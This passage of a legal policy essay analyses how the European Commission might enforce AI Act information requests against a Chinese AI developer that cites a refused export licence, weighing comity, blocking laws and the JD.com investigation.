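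### A Chinese developer cites a refused licence

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou sells access to its model through a subsidiary in Milan, and the AI Office asks for the source code of its training system. The developer immediately applies for an export licence and asks the Commission for more time. Six weeks later, the Chinese authorities refuse the licence.

The developer can prove that it asked its government and was refused, which Nuctech could not do. But if engineers in Milan can open the code from their own computers, the Commission would say that the information is already accessible in Europe, as it did about Nuctech's emails. The developer has a better case if only staff in Hangzhou have access.

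The judges might also examine the refusal as the US Supreme Court recommended in the vitamin C litigation, although nothing obliges them to. If the Chinese authorities had licensed the same code to a private customer in Singapore, the refusal would look more like an attempt to stop the investigation than to protect sensitive technology. If the authorities had refused every foreign applicant, the judges would have more reason to believe the stated purpose.

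Even a genuine refusal of permission might not excuse the developer. The president of the General Court wrote that companies in the EU market cannot, in principle, rely on foreign rules, and did not limit this to companies that had failed to ask for permission. The developer could most realistically aim for a lower fine, like the airlines' 15% reduction. It should also offer whatever the refusal does not cover, such as API access and a written account of its safety tests.

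Regardless of the fine, the developer could lose access to the European market. Under its procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, so a missing file alone would not be enough. A developer might challenge this power because it appears in those rules and not in the Act's own articles on enforcement.

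### Does comity reward blocking laws?

Critics of comity say it gives companies an excuse not to comply and encourages governments to create more excuses. If the Commission dropped a request whenever a foreign ministry objected, any government with an AI company to protect could pass a blocking law. European developers would then answer every question, while their foreign rivals answered only some. China has already used its April 2026 regulation twice, both times against Commission investigations.

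The counterargument is that ignoring foreign laws also does harm. When China's Justice Ministry issued its second order, over the online retailer JD.com, it said China would "resolutely retaliate" if the EU persisted, according to Reuters' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe*. Retaliation could hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with the case. If complying could lead to prison at home, a company may also refuse whatever the Commission does, so a large fine would punish it without producing the information.

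The JD.com case suggests that a blocking order need not end an investigation. The Commission was examining whether Chinese subsidies had helped JD.com bid $2.5 billion for Ceconomy, a German electronics retailer. It sent JD.com its objections on 22 July 2026, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026), and China issued its blocking order on 19 August. The next day an EU filing showed that JD.com had offered concessions, Reuters' *Chinese e-commerce giant JD.com offers EU remedies in Ceconomy takeover probe* reports. In September the Commission was still working on the case and planned to decide by 23 October, according to Reuters' *JD.com's Ceconomy concessions face criticism*. One of the concessions, letting smaller rivals use JD.com's European logistics at fair rates, did not obviously require JD.com to send information out of China.

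The Commission could reduce the incentive to pass blocking laws by giving less deference to laws that exist to frustrate foreign requests for evidence than to a country's ordinary rules. The American Law Institute took this approach in a passage that the US Supreme Court quoted in *Aérospatiale*. A secrecy law that binds everyone and predates the dispute would then count for more than an order a ministry issues to stop one investigation. Governments could still abuse ordinary laws, for example by classifying every embarrassing test, but they would have to accept the same secrecy at home.

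Blackmun's objection that judges should leave such disputes to governments applies less to the Commission, because it both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade agreements for the EU. It can ask American or Chinese officials to release a document before punishing the company that withheld it. It also has time for such talks, since the procedural rules allow it five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. But if a dangerous model is already on sale, Europeans would remain exposed to it during the talks.
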